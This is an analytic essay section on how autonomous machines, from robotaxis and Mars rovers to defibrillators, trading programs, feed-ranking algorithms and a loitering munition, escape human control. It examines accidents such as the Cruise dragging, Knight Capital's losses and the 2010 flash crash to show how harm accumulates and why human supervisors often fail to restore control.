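Waymo doesn't publish how long a car runs between depot visits. The February figures average about 190 miles a day per car, and an electric car that drives that far needs regular charging, so a run probably lasts between several hours and a day. The car meets thousands of changes in its surroundings in that time, so the period is fairly extended when measured by the number of changes, which is the measure that best suits Bekey's purpose.

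Waymo's cars do not meet the strict reading of the definition, because the company can park them, agents can advise them, and a regulator can change the area where they may drive. They do meet the loose reading when driving on surface streets within their operating domain, except when a car cannot continue without an answer from an agent, and only Waymo knows how often that happens.

### A Mars rover and an ocean glider

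NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in February 2021. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach it, so nobody can steer it around rocks in real time. Instead, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California give it a destination and any areas to avoid, and leave much of the driving to a program called AutoNav.

AutoNav takes pairs of images with the rover's cameras and turns them into a height map. It generates many possible paths across the map and ranks them with a quick estimate of slope, roughness and distance. It then checks the best few more carefully, estimating how far the rover would tilt and whether a rock could strike its underside. The rover starts along the best path that passes this check. It processes the next images while driving, whereas earlier rovers mostly had to stop for this computation.

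Verma and colleagues (2023) report in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* that AutoNav evaluated 88 per cent of the 17.7 kilometres Perseverance drove in its first Martian year. The longest stretch without human review was 699.9 metres. The Opportunity rover evaluated only 2.4 kilometres of its route this way over 14 years.

The 88 per cent is a share of distance, and it can mislead about how the rover spent its time. At its top speed of about 150 metres an hour, the rover would cover 17.7 kilometres in less than 120 hours, or under 1 per cent of a Martian year, which lasts 687 Earth days. The actual driving time was longer, but still a very small part of the year. For most of the remaining time, the rover stood still while it recharged its batteries, communicated with orbiters or carried out observations that people had chosen. It has some autonomy then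 too, because another program picks out interesting rocks in wide-angle images and points instruments at them before anyone on Earth has seen the pictures.

The team usually sends a new plan every Martian day, with longer ones to cover weekends. When a plan ends, the rover waits. About every two years the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, and NASA stops sending commands for around two weeks. The team keeps the rover parked during that time, doing simple jobs such as monitoring the weather, even though this could be its best chance to demonstrate autonomy. People's reluctance to risk a machine they cannot repair limits the rover's autonomy as much as its software does.

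In December 2025 the laboratory had Claude, Anthropic's language model, plan the waypoints for two of the rover's drives using images taken from orbit. Engineers tested the resulting commands on a simulated rover before sending them. Although a person no longer had to choose the route, the rover was no more autonomous than before, because the plan still came from outside it.

An ocean glider gets fewer instructions and depends on them less. It is torpedo-shaped, about as long as a person, and has no propeller in its basic form. It pumps fluid or moves a piston to become slightly heavier or lighter than the water, and its short wings turn the sinking and rising into slow forward motion. Underwater it has no satellite navigation or radio link, so it estimates its position from its heading, angle and rate of descent. When it surfaces, it compares this estimate with a satellite fix. The difference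 shows how far the current has pushed the glider, which then corrects its heading for the next dive.

Pilots on shore can send a glider new waypoints each time it surfaces, usually every few hours. If they send none, it keeps following the ones it has. Rules in its software bring it to the surface if it leaks, goes too deep or runs low on power. In 2009 a Slocum glider from Rutgers University in New Jersey crossed the Atlantic in 221 days, covering about 7,400 kilometres. Rutgers and the manufacturer, Teledyne Marine, launched a larger one in October 2025 to try to circle the world, which they expected to take about five years.

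Both machines work in real surroundings. Martian ground hardly changes, so the rover encounters almost nothing new unless it moves. The sea moves constantly, but the glider mostly just corrects for the average current. The glider's program is so simple that many people would call it automation rather than AI. The rover's path planner is easier to call AI, at least under definitions that do not require learning.

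On the strict reading, the rover and the glider both fail over a whole mission because people keep sending them instructions. They come close to passing between messages, when nobody can reach them in time. On the loose reading, the rover passes only within a plan, so for a day or a few days at a time, whereas the glider would keep going for weeks without its pilots, although it might end up somewhere useless. Even a day is far longer than the interval of a little over 20 minutes that Hew gave for Mars rovers in 2006.

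### Implanted defibrillators

An implanted defibrillator is a small device under the skin of the chest, usually with a wire into the heart. It gives an electric shock if the heart has a rhythm that would otherwise kill the patient within minutes. Nobody can approve the shock first, because the patient may be unconscious and the doctor who set up the device may be elsewhere.

The device measures the time between heartbeats, which is 300 milliseconds at 200 beats a minute, and counts how many recent gaps were shorter than a limit the doctor has set. If the fast rhythm lasts long enough, the device checks whether it might be harmless, because exercise and some disorders of the heart's upper chambers also produce a fast pulse and a shock is not the right treatment for either. It can check how suddenly the fast beats began, how regular they are and whether the shape of the electrical signal matches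 a stored template of the patient's normal beat. If the rhythm still seems dangerous, the device may try a short burst of rapid pacing, which most patients barely feel. If that fails, it charges a capacitor, usually checks the rhythm once more and delivers the shock.

Mistaken shocks used to be common. Daubert and colleagues (2008) found that 11.5 per cent of 719 patients from a large trial called MADIT II received at least one inappropriate shock. These made up nearly a third of all shock episodes. The most frequent cause was atrial fibrillation, a fast and irregular rhythm in the upper chambers that the devices misclassified as a lethal one.

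A later trial showed how much depends on a few numbers people choose beforehand. Moss and colleagues (2012), in *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming*, randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three settings and followed them for an average of 1.4 years.

| Setting | When the device began treatment | Patients with inappropriate treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | After 2.5 seconds at 170–199 beats a minute, or 1 second at 200 or more | 20% |
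| High rate | After 2.5 seconds at 200 or more | 4% |
| Long delay | After 60 seconds at 170–199, 12 seconds at 200–249, or 2.5 seconds at 250 or more | 5% |

These percentages include pacing as well as shocks, so they cannot be compared with the 11.5 per cent. Deaths were 55 per cent lower with the high-rate setting than with the conventional one. Many treatments that doctors had thought necessary were apparently for rhythms that would have stopped by themselves. In PainFree SST, a trial of newer detection software, 1.5 to 2.5 per cent of patients had an inappropriate shock within a year, depending on the type of device.

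The device operates in a human heart, which is physical, changes slowly and cannot be reset. Disease progresses, drugs alter the heart's rhythm, and a cracked wire can produce electrical noise that resembles a fast pulse. Over the battery's life of roughly ten years, a clinic typically receives data from the device every few months and sees the patient less often. A doctor can change the limits at those visits. In most models, a magnet over the chest stops the shocks while it stays there.

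The device fails the strict reading because a doctor can intervene or someone can apply a magnet, although the magnet doesn't help a patient who is alone when the device misreads a rhythm. It meets the loose reading more clearly than any other machine considered here, since it never waits for a person to respond and would keep working for years without support from a clinic.

It is less certain that the defibrillator counts as AI. It does one job, so it is narrow, but people write its rules by hand, so definitions of AI that require learning exclude it. Matching a noisy signal to a template is a modest case of what Sifakis calls perception, though, which would put the defibrillator above his thermostat. Manufacturers have started to use learned models for related tasks. Medtronic, for example, uses deep learning to filter false alarms from its implanted heart monitors, but that software runs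 on the company's servers and gives no shocks. The defibrillator is therefore good evidence that a narrow machine can run alone for a decade, but weaker evidence that narrow AI can.

### Trading programs and social media ranking

Programs that trade shares and programs that choose what people see on social media make far more decisions than anyone could approve, and they work in surroundings that nobody can reset. People control them by setting limits in advance, watching totals and changing the software often.

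A trading program may follow hand-written rules, a model trained on past prices, or a mixture. It usually runs for one session at a time, which is six and a half hours on the New York Stock Exchange, but a program that trades cryptocurrency never has to stop. Since 2010, American regulators have required brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange and to block those that exceed preset amounts of money or look like errors. The broker must control these checks itself, so a client's program cannot switch them off.

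A 2017 European Union regulation on algorithmic trading requires firms to watch all their programs in real time while they send orders. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that triggers them. Each firm must have a kill function that can cancel all its unexecuted orders at once. It also needs a throttle that disables the system after a strategy has repeated a set number of times, until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

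The kill function does nothing until someone uses it, and it cannot undo completed trades, so its value depends on how much a program can lose before a person reacts. The throttle, by contrast, works automatically. A program that could otherwise run indefinitely must eventually wait for a human, and on the loose reading it is autonomous only up to that point. If the limit is high, however, the program may never reach it in an ordinary day.

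The exchanges add their own control. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7 per cent in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. At 20 per cent, it stops until the next day. The whole market around a trading program can therefore be halted at once, a protection that a delivery robot on a pavement does not have.

Ranking systems run for much longer. When somebody opens a social media app, the system gathers candidate posts, predicts how likely the person is to respond to each and puts them in order. Twitter, now X, described its system in *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (2023). The system selected about 1,500 candidates from hundreds of millions of posts and scored them using a neural network with about 48 million parameters. Filters then removed posts from blocked accounts and stopped one author from filling the feed. The process ran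 about five billion times a day and took less than 1.5 seconds on average.

At this speed, engineers can supervise the system only by watching averages. They try a change on a small share of users, compare results such as time spent and complaints, and then extend or withdraw it. They can also act quickly. Around the 2020 American election, Facebook prepared emergency measures, which staff called "break glass" measures, to slow the spread of certain kinds of post. These methods give engineers strong control over what the system does in general, but the software still decides what appears in each feed.

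Retraining raises a problem that the other machines do not, because a system that changes every few minutes would have no extended runs if every update ended an autonomous run. But most of these changes come from automatic training, not from people writing them. Twitter's network trained continuously on what users did. A 2022 paper from ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, describes Monolith, a recommendation system that learns from new clicks as they arrive and can pass much of what it has learned to the live service every minute.

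Since no person decides on such an update, it is better to treat it as part of the run than as the end of it. The system is then adjusting itself, so it is less narrow on Kriuk's test than a model that engineers retrain by hand each quarter, even though it still does only one thing. People still choose what it learns to predict. They could switch off the learning, but the feed would keep working for some time with the model it had.

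The users' clicks are not external control either, although they shape everything the system does. The system responds to them as a driverless car responds to a red light. No user directs the ranking, and hardly any could predict a given click's effect on it.

Trading and ranking programs both fail the strict reading, because staff can stop or alter them at any time. Under the loose reading, a trading program qualifies for a session or until a limit stops it, and a ranking system qualifies until someone deliberately changes it, which at a large company is unlikely to take very long. Mistakes also come to light sooner in trading. A losing trade appears in the accounts within seconds, while a feed that slowly makes its readers angrier may look like a success in the figures engineers watch.

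### The Harpy

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, a cross between a drone and a missile. A crew launches it from a container on a truck towards an area where they expect enemy air-defence radars. The Harpy circles there, and if it detects a signal that matches one in its library of hostile radars, it dives at the source and explodes.

Scharre (2018), in *Army of None*, treats the Harpy as one of the few weapons in service that choose their own targets. The people who launch it decide to destroy whatever enemy radars are operating in a certain area during a certain period, without knowing which radar it will hit or whether it will hit one at all. A conventional anti-radar missile can also home in on a signal, but it flies for only minutes, so the pilot normally fires it at a radar that is already transmitting.

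The original Harpy can fly for about two and a half hours, according to Scharre, and the maker advertises around nine for the current version. Both times are much shorter than the glider's voyage or the defibrillator's battery life, but they are long enough for the situation on the ground to change. For example, the enemy could move a radar next to a hospital after the launch, and the Harpy could not detect the hospital because it senses radio signals.

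The maker markets the Harpy as a "fire and forget" weapon but advertises operator control as a feature of its sister model, the Harop. The Harop carries a camera and a data link. An operator watches the picture, chooses the target and can break off the attack during the dive and send the aircraft back to circling. The difference is partly technical, because a simple receiver can recognise a radar by its transmissions, whereas picking out a vehicle or a building has usually required a person to look at the picture.

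The original Harpy is the only system here that meets the strict reading on control, because nobody can redirect it after launch. It would fail only a test that counts programmers as controllers, like the one in The Strategist, because people choose the signals in its library.

The Harpy is also easier than a landmine to classify as more than a trigger. It searches, compares signals and flies, which arguably meets the conditions that Lin and colleagues set for a "smart" mine to count as a robot. Matching a signal against a library may not count as AI, and the same doubt applied to the defibrillator's template. If it does, the Harpy is a very simple narrow AI, and it meets the hardest of Bekey's three clauses more fully than the far more sophisticated Waymo does.

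### Verdicts

The verdicts below concern control after activation. The length of a run has its own column.

| System | Narrow AI? | Surroundings | Who can direct it, and how often | Length of a run | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo car | Yes | City streets; change every few seconds | Remote staff on request, at an undisclosed rate; the company can park the fleet | Probably hours to a day | Fails | Passes for driving on surface streets, except when the car must wait for an answer |
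| Perseverance rover | Yes, for its driving software | Unfamiliar ground that hardly changes | Engineers, usually once a Martian day | One to a few days per plan | Fails, though nobody can intervene in time during a drive | Passes within a plan |
| Ocean glider | Narrow, but closer to automation | Moving water, mostly slow to change | Pilots, at any surfacing | Months | Fails, except during a dive | Passes |
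| Implanted defibrillator | Narrow; AI only if hand-written rules count | A human heart; changes over months, with sudden emergencies | Doctors, at occasional visits; anyone with a magnet | About ten years | Fails | Passes |
| Trading program | Yes, if it learns; otherwise doubtful | Live markets; change in fractions of a second | Staff, at any moment; automatic limits | A session, or continuous for cryptocurrency | Fails | Passes until a limit stops it |
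| Social media ranking | Yes, though it adapts itself | Users and posts; change constantly | Engineers, by frequent changes and emergency measures | Continuous between deliberate changes | Fails | Passes |
| Harpy (original version) | Narrow; AI only if signal matching counts | A battlefield; can change within minutes | Nobody after launch | About two and a half hours | Passes | Passes |

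## How harm builds up when a system runs unattended

A robotaxi, an ocean glider and an implanted defibrillator can each run with nobody directing them, and a fault in any of them can continue until someone or something stops it. The total harm depends on how often faults occur, how much damage each one does per hour, and how long it lasts.

### The arithmetic of faults and checks

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a machine develops faults at a constant rate r, so that it is no likelier to fail in its hundredth hour than in its first. The chance of at least one fault in a run of T hours is:

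P = 1 − e^(−rT)

A machine that averages one fault per 10,000 hours has a 6.9 per cent chance of a fault during 30 days (720 hours) of continuous running, so its owner might reasonably leave it unattended. A company running 1,000 of these machines all day accumulates 24,000 machine-hours daily and should expect 2.4 faults a day. It needs a permanent repair crew, even though each machine is as reliable as before.

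A constant rate is a poor description of a machine that wears out or whose surroundings change. If the rate instead grows each hour by 1 per cent of its starting value, r₀, the formula becomes:

P = 1 − e^(−r₀(T + 0.005T²))

The single machine's chance of a fault in 720 hours is now about 28 per cent. The growth matters mainly in long runs because of the squared term. Over 24 hours, it raises the chance only from 0.24 to 0.27 per cent.

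Suppose someone checks the machine every D hours, and a fault does c dollars of harm per hour until a check finds it. A fault is equally likely to begin at any point between two checks, so on average it lasts D/2 hours and costs cD/2 dollars. The table uses c = $100 an hour and the original constant rate.

| Time between checks | Average time a fault lasts | Average cost of a fault | Faulty machines at any moment in a fleet of 1,000 |
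|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | $50 | 0.05 |
| 1 day | 12 hours | $1,200 | 1.2 |
| 1 week | 3.5 days | $8,400 | 8.4 |
| 30 days | 15 days | $36,000 | 36 |

Checking twice as often reduces the expected harm by as much as halving the fault rate does, and it may be much cheaper. The estimate cD/2 is optimistic, though, because it assumes that every check finds the fault. If a check has only an even chance of finding it, the average fault lasts three times as long. If the people checking are watching the wrong measure, the fault lasts until something else reveals it. The estimate also assumes that harm builds up at a constant rate. If the hourly harm instead grows in proportion to the time since the fault began, doubling the interval between checks quadruples the average harm per fault.

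### An unforeseen situation: Cruise in October 2023

On 2 October 2023, an empty driverless taxi ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman (2024) reconstructs the event in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, drawing on an investigation that Cruise commissioned.

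The pedestrian had crossed in front of the taxi against the signal and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her there, and she ended up in the taxi's path. The times below are measured from the moment the taxi hit her.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The taxi's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian are consistent with a collision, but its software does not consider one |
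| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 miles an hour |
| −2.0 | The taxi's software loses track of her, and afterwards detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane about 21 feet ahead; braking now would avoid her completely |
| −0.25 | The taxi sends its first steering and braking commands |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 miles an hour, and its software records a side impact |
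| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect to its video and sound |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip puts the taxi into a degraded mode, and it begins to slow |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The taxi pulled over because its designers wanted it to leave the traffic lane after a collision and reach a stable stop, which engineers call a "minimal risk condition". This is sensible after a scrape along the side, but it was disastrous here because a woman was under the car. The software did not recognise that she was there, although a side camera showed her legs throughout. The investigators identified no hardware or software failure, because the design did not cover this situation. Without the wheel slip, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

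The lack of human control caused the dragging, but at most it contributed to the first impact. The Nissan's driver started the accident. Koopman thinks a safety driver in the taxi might have slowed down on seeing the danger develop, which would have prevented or softened the first impact, but this is uncertain. The case is much stronger for the dragging, because Cruise's own investigators accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without looking into it.

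*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that even without a driver on board, the taxi could have avoided the dragging entirely by waiting for confirmation from remote staff. The staff connected within five seconds, but the taxi had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again. Koopman suggests that Cruise's designers may have been reacting to public criticism of its robotaxis for blocking traffic. If so, they reduced a frequent problem in a way that made a rare accident worse.

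The danger continued after the fault was found, because Cruise kept its fleet on the road. Its chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event". California suspended the company's permits 22 days after the crash, and in early November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. The harm from a fault therefore depends on how long it takes to correct every copy, which can be far longer than it takes to notice the fault.

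### A wrong objective: Twitter's ranking algorithm

A system can also do harm by succeeding at the task its engineers set. Social media companies want to keep users entertained, but *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that this goal is too general for deciding which post to show next. The software needs a measurable substitute. In April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a tweet, share it or spend at least two minutes on it.

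Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested what this objective selects. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. A browser extension that the users installed collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, judging what emotions each author was expressing, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan each one was and whether it was hostile to the other side.

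The chronological tweets are needed for comparison because someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets in any order. An angry feed alone is therefore not evidence that the algorithm added to the anger. The effects below, from Milli and colleagues' 2023 preprint of the same audit, are differences between the algorithm's selection and the chronological one. They are given in standard deviations, which measure how much the ratings of chronological tweets ordinarily vary.

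| Outcome | Effect of the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Anxiety in the tweets | +0.23 |
| Sadness in the tweets | +0.22 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 |

The effect on anger is moderate and the others are small, but all remained statistically significant after correcting for the 26 outcomes tested. GPT-4's ratings of the tweets' content showed a similar pattern. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm chose for them. They reported feeling more of every emotion measured, including happiness, so the algorithm did not only make them feel worse.

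The audit measured reactions to about 20 tweets in one sitting, so it cannot establish whether months of such tweets make people lastingly more hostile. Multiplying a small effect by the number of tweets a person reads does not answer that question either.

A newer audit suggests how the problem could reinforce itself. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024. They labelled each post by the values it expressed, such as tradition or caring for others, and compared these with the user's own stated values. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The correlation between users' values and those the algorithm promoted was −0.15.

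One possible reason is that people reply to posts they object to. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so an angry reply may lead it to show the user more such posts, which provoke more replies. This loop is plausible, but Epstein and colleagues did not test it directly, and their data on what participants did next covered only 961 actions by 149 people. The loop also may not affect everyone, since the mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication it disappeared for Republicans.

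The lack of human control was mostly incidental to the harm in this case. Twitter's engineers chose what the algorithm predicted and could change it whenever they liked. An editor who approved each post by the same measure would presumably have chosen much the same posts, though far fewer of them. More frequent checks would not have helped if they measured only engagement. Researchers found the harm by asking users what they wanted.

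Changing the objective may reduce one problem but create another. Milli and colleagues also built each participant a feed from the tweets they said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more tweets that matched the participant's existing beliefs.

### A changing world: models that age

Distribution shift can make a good model perform badly even if its code doesn't change. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, a review of AI in radiology, describes three ways this happens. The inputs can change, as when a hospital's patients become older on average. The condition the model looks for can become more or less common. The correct answer for a given input can also change, for example because the hospital revises its diagnostic rules.

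A model's alarms can become much less reliable when a disease becomes rarer, even if the model still treats each patient the same way. Suppose a model detects 90 per cent of cases and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of healthy patients. If one patient in ten has the disease, 1,000 patients produce 90 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so two alarms in three are right. If the disease becomes ten times rarer, the same number of patients produces 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones. Only about one alarm in seven is then right, and staff may start to ignore them all.

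In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) presented what they called the first analysis of AI "aging", the decline in a model's quality as time passes since its last training. They applied four standard types of model to datasets from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather, and found several patterns of decline. An owner therefore cannot assume that a model will deteriorate at the steady rate given by the formula above. The models were small by today's standards, and the work is best read as an early description of the problem. Waymo's repeated trouble with freeway closures in 2026 suggests that more recent systems also have this problem.

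Regular retraining is the usual remedy, and a ranking system can retrain itself continuously. This works when the new data are a fair guide to what people want from the system. If Epstein and colleagues are right about replies, X's algorithm was learning partly from reactions it had provoked. Such a system can keep up with changes in the world and still get worse. The radiology review likewise lists the growing use of AI among the things that can change a hospital's data.

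As a model ages, changes in the world cause it to make mistakes, even with a supervisor present. Running it without control increases the harm, because the number of further mistakes depends on how soon someone compares its answers with the correct ones. Sometimes the correct answers aren't available until later. A lender cannot fully check predictions about two-year loans until two years have passed, however many people it assigns to the job.

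### Speed: Knight Capital in August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its automated order router spent about 45 minutes making trades that nobody had asked for, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The router followed hand-written rules, so many people would not call it AI, but a program built with machine learning and connected to the same market could lose money just as fast.

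*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes a router that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. The router contained a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it in the router. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counting step to another part of the software, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked after the change.

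In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. When orders with that flag reached the eighth server on 1 August, it ran the old function, which no longer had a working check for when to stop.

The router turned the server's 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

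From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not act on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit. If the positions grew steadily, they passed that limit in about a second, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop the router.

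Senior staff saw the positions building up when the market opened, but their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. While the router was still trading, the technology team tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made things worse, because those servers then began running Power Peg as well.

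The cause was a routine human mistake, a botched installation, and the absence of control let it grow into a loss that threatened the firm. More people at the screens would probably not have helped much, since at $10 million a minute even a five-minute response would have cost $50 million. Knight needed an automatic limit, which it already had for certain strategies in one of its trading groups. The SEC (2013) fined the firm $12 million in its first case under the rule that requires brokers to control their access to the market.

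Knight had an earlier, less expensive warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate live price quotes, which cost nearly $7.5 million. The firm corrected that system but did not consider whether its others could go wrong in a similar way.

### Interaction between systems: the flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour, with no news to explain it. The Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points, most of them in under five minutes. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent and were back at $39.51 within four minutes.

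*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official account by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Traders were already nervous when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500 share index. The company sold through a program set to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

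High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. They do not hold large amounts for long, and they were soon selling contracts to one another. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds while buying only about 200 more than they sold.

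This probably made the selling program sell too quickly, because it set its pace by trading volume. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, and the program's target for the next minute is 900. If fast traders pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 80,000, the target rises to 7,200, although there are no new buyers. These figures are invented, but volume per minute during the crash did rise to nearly eight times its earlier level.

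By 2:45:28 the offers to buy E-minis had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and began to recover. Many individual shares took longer to recover, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices that differed by at least 60 per cent from those a few minutes earlier.

#### The dispute over the cause

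Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts at each price before slower traders could. Their later journal version is more restrained, emphasising that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. It also shows that these traders could absorb little of the selling. Together with the slower market makers, they never held more than about 6,000 contracts net, compared with the 75,000 on sale.

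The CFTC (2015) alleged that a person also contributed to the conditions behind the crash. It charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, which in his case meant placing large sell orders that he never intended to complete. Sarao later admitted to the CFTC that he had manipulated the E-mini market on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that he received a year's home detention after helping the government identify other cheats.

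In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined every E-mini order by the millisecond and found it highly unlikely that Sarao's manipulation that day caused the collapse. His orders were far from the current price, and orders that far away had almost no effect on later prices. Their results fit the official explanation better, but they warn that nobody can rerun the day or inspect the programs that were trading.

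Other work focuses more on market structure. Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper titled *The Flash Crash*, offer suggestive evidence that traders who normally keep prices in line across exchanges stopped doing so, which left the large seller dependent on buyers in one place. *Rock around the Clock* (2014) describes a simulated market in which flash crashes occurred only when high-frequency traders were present. The simulation supports the idea that fast trading can make a market fragile, though its result depends on the rules its designers gave the traders.

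The large sale is the best-supported trigger, and the disagreement is mainly about why the market was fragile enough for one sale to have such a large effect. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, was probably right to say in the statement *Crash Cart* that there was no single culprit.

The lack of control made this harm worse too. A sale of $4.1 billion on a nervous day would have pushed prices down whoever carried it out, but a human broker might have paused when the buyers disappeared. Each firm could switch off its own program, but none could control the programs' combined effect. The exchange could, and its five-second pause in trading came just before prices recovered. The pause may not have caused the recovery, however. Aldrich and colleagues found that one public data feed had been reporting trades up to 90 seconds late, and that the recovery began just after the feed started to label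 them as delayed. They could not yet say whether the delays helped cause the crash or were a symptom of it.

### The comparison with people

People fail too, so these systems should be judged against human error rates, not perfection. A human driver hit the pedestrian in San Francisco before the taxi did, and fled. A human technician missed Knight's eighth server. Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than average human drivers, so refusing to use such cars until they never fail would probably lead to more injuries than it prevented.

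A driverless taxi can be judged fairly only if the standard stays the same. Koopman complains that Cruise's investigators kept changing theirs. They treated the taxi as a superhuman driver when it accelerated towards a woman in a crosswalk because it predicted she would be gone in time. They compared it with an ordinary person when it was slow to brake, and with an immature machine when it failed to recognise what was under its wheels. Held consistently to the standard of a careful driver, the taxi did badly after the first impact, whatever its average record.

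Error rates also leave out the size of each error. A human trader probably makes more mistakes per thousand orders than a working router does. But a person who misunderstands an order will usually send only one or a few wrong orders, and cannot make 1,500 trades a second. A fair comparison would use the expected harm for the same amount of work, which depends on how often mistakes happen, how long they last, and how much damage they do.

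Systems with the same expected harm can still differ in how that harm is spread over time. Suppose human drivers working in shifts keep 1,000 cars on the road around the clock, and each car has a serious error at an invented rate of once per 10,000 hours, independently of the others. They make about 876 errors a year, and perhaps eight on their worst day. A driverless fleet of the same size has half that error rate on ordinary days, but once a year 100 cars at once meet a situation their software cannot handle. The fleet makes about 538 errors a year, 100 of them on one day. A city with enough ambulances for eight crashes might reasonably hesitate to adopt the fleet, even though it would have fewer injuries over the year.

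Some systems have no human record to compare with. No staff could rank posts for hundreds of millions of people, so the realistic alternative to Twitter's algorithm was a different algorithm or a plain chronological feed, which is why Milli and colleagues used a chronological feed as their baseline. For a driverless taxi or a trading program, the alternatives include the same machine with a person monitoring it, and that comparison depends on how well people monitor.

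## Whether a human supervisor restores control

The usual remedy for a machine that might go wrong unattended is a person who watches it and can intervene, and some laws require one. The supervisor must know that something is wrong, understand enough to choose the right response, and have time to respond, authority to act, and a working way to stop the system.

A human supervisor can lack the warning, understanding, time, authority or means needed to restore control. Knight Capital's staff had no proper alert, and when they noticed the trouble, they misunderstood it and made it worse. Cruise's taxi moved off again before its remote staff had time to respond. During the flash crash, no trading firm had authority over another firm's programs. Robert Morris had no working means of stopping his worm.

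A supervisor needs all five conditions, so small weaknesses in each add up. If each condition holds nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five hold only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). In practice the figure would be somewhat higher, because the conditions often fail together. For example, a person short of time usually also understands less.

The requirement for time can be written as:

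t(notice) + t(understand) + t(act) < t(harm)

t(harm) is the time from the start of a fault until it is too late to prevent the damage. An earlier alarm reduces the left side, and a slower machine increases the right side.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why a very reliable machine tends to have a poor supervisor. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where engineers automated routine control and left a person to handle anything abnormal. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator keeps whatever the designer could not automate, which usually means monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

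Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting in a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only monitoring the process, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. Taking over is also likely to require more skill than usual, because the process will probably be behaving abnormally by then.

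Operators who only watch also know less about the current state of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator responding to a sudden alarm has no time for this. There was also some concern that supervisors at the time were relying on skills from their years of manual control, which later generations would never acquire.

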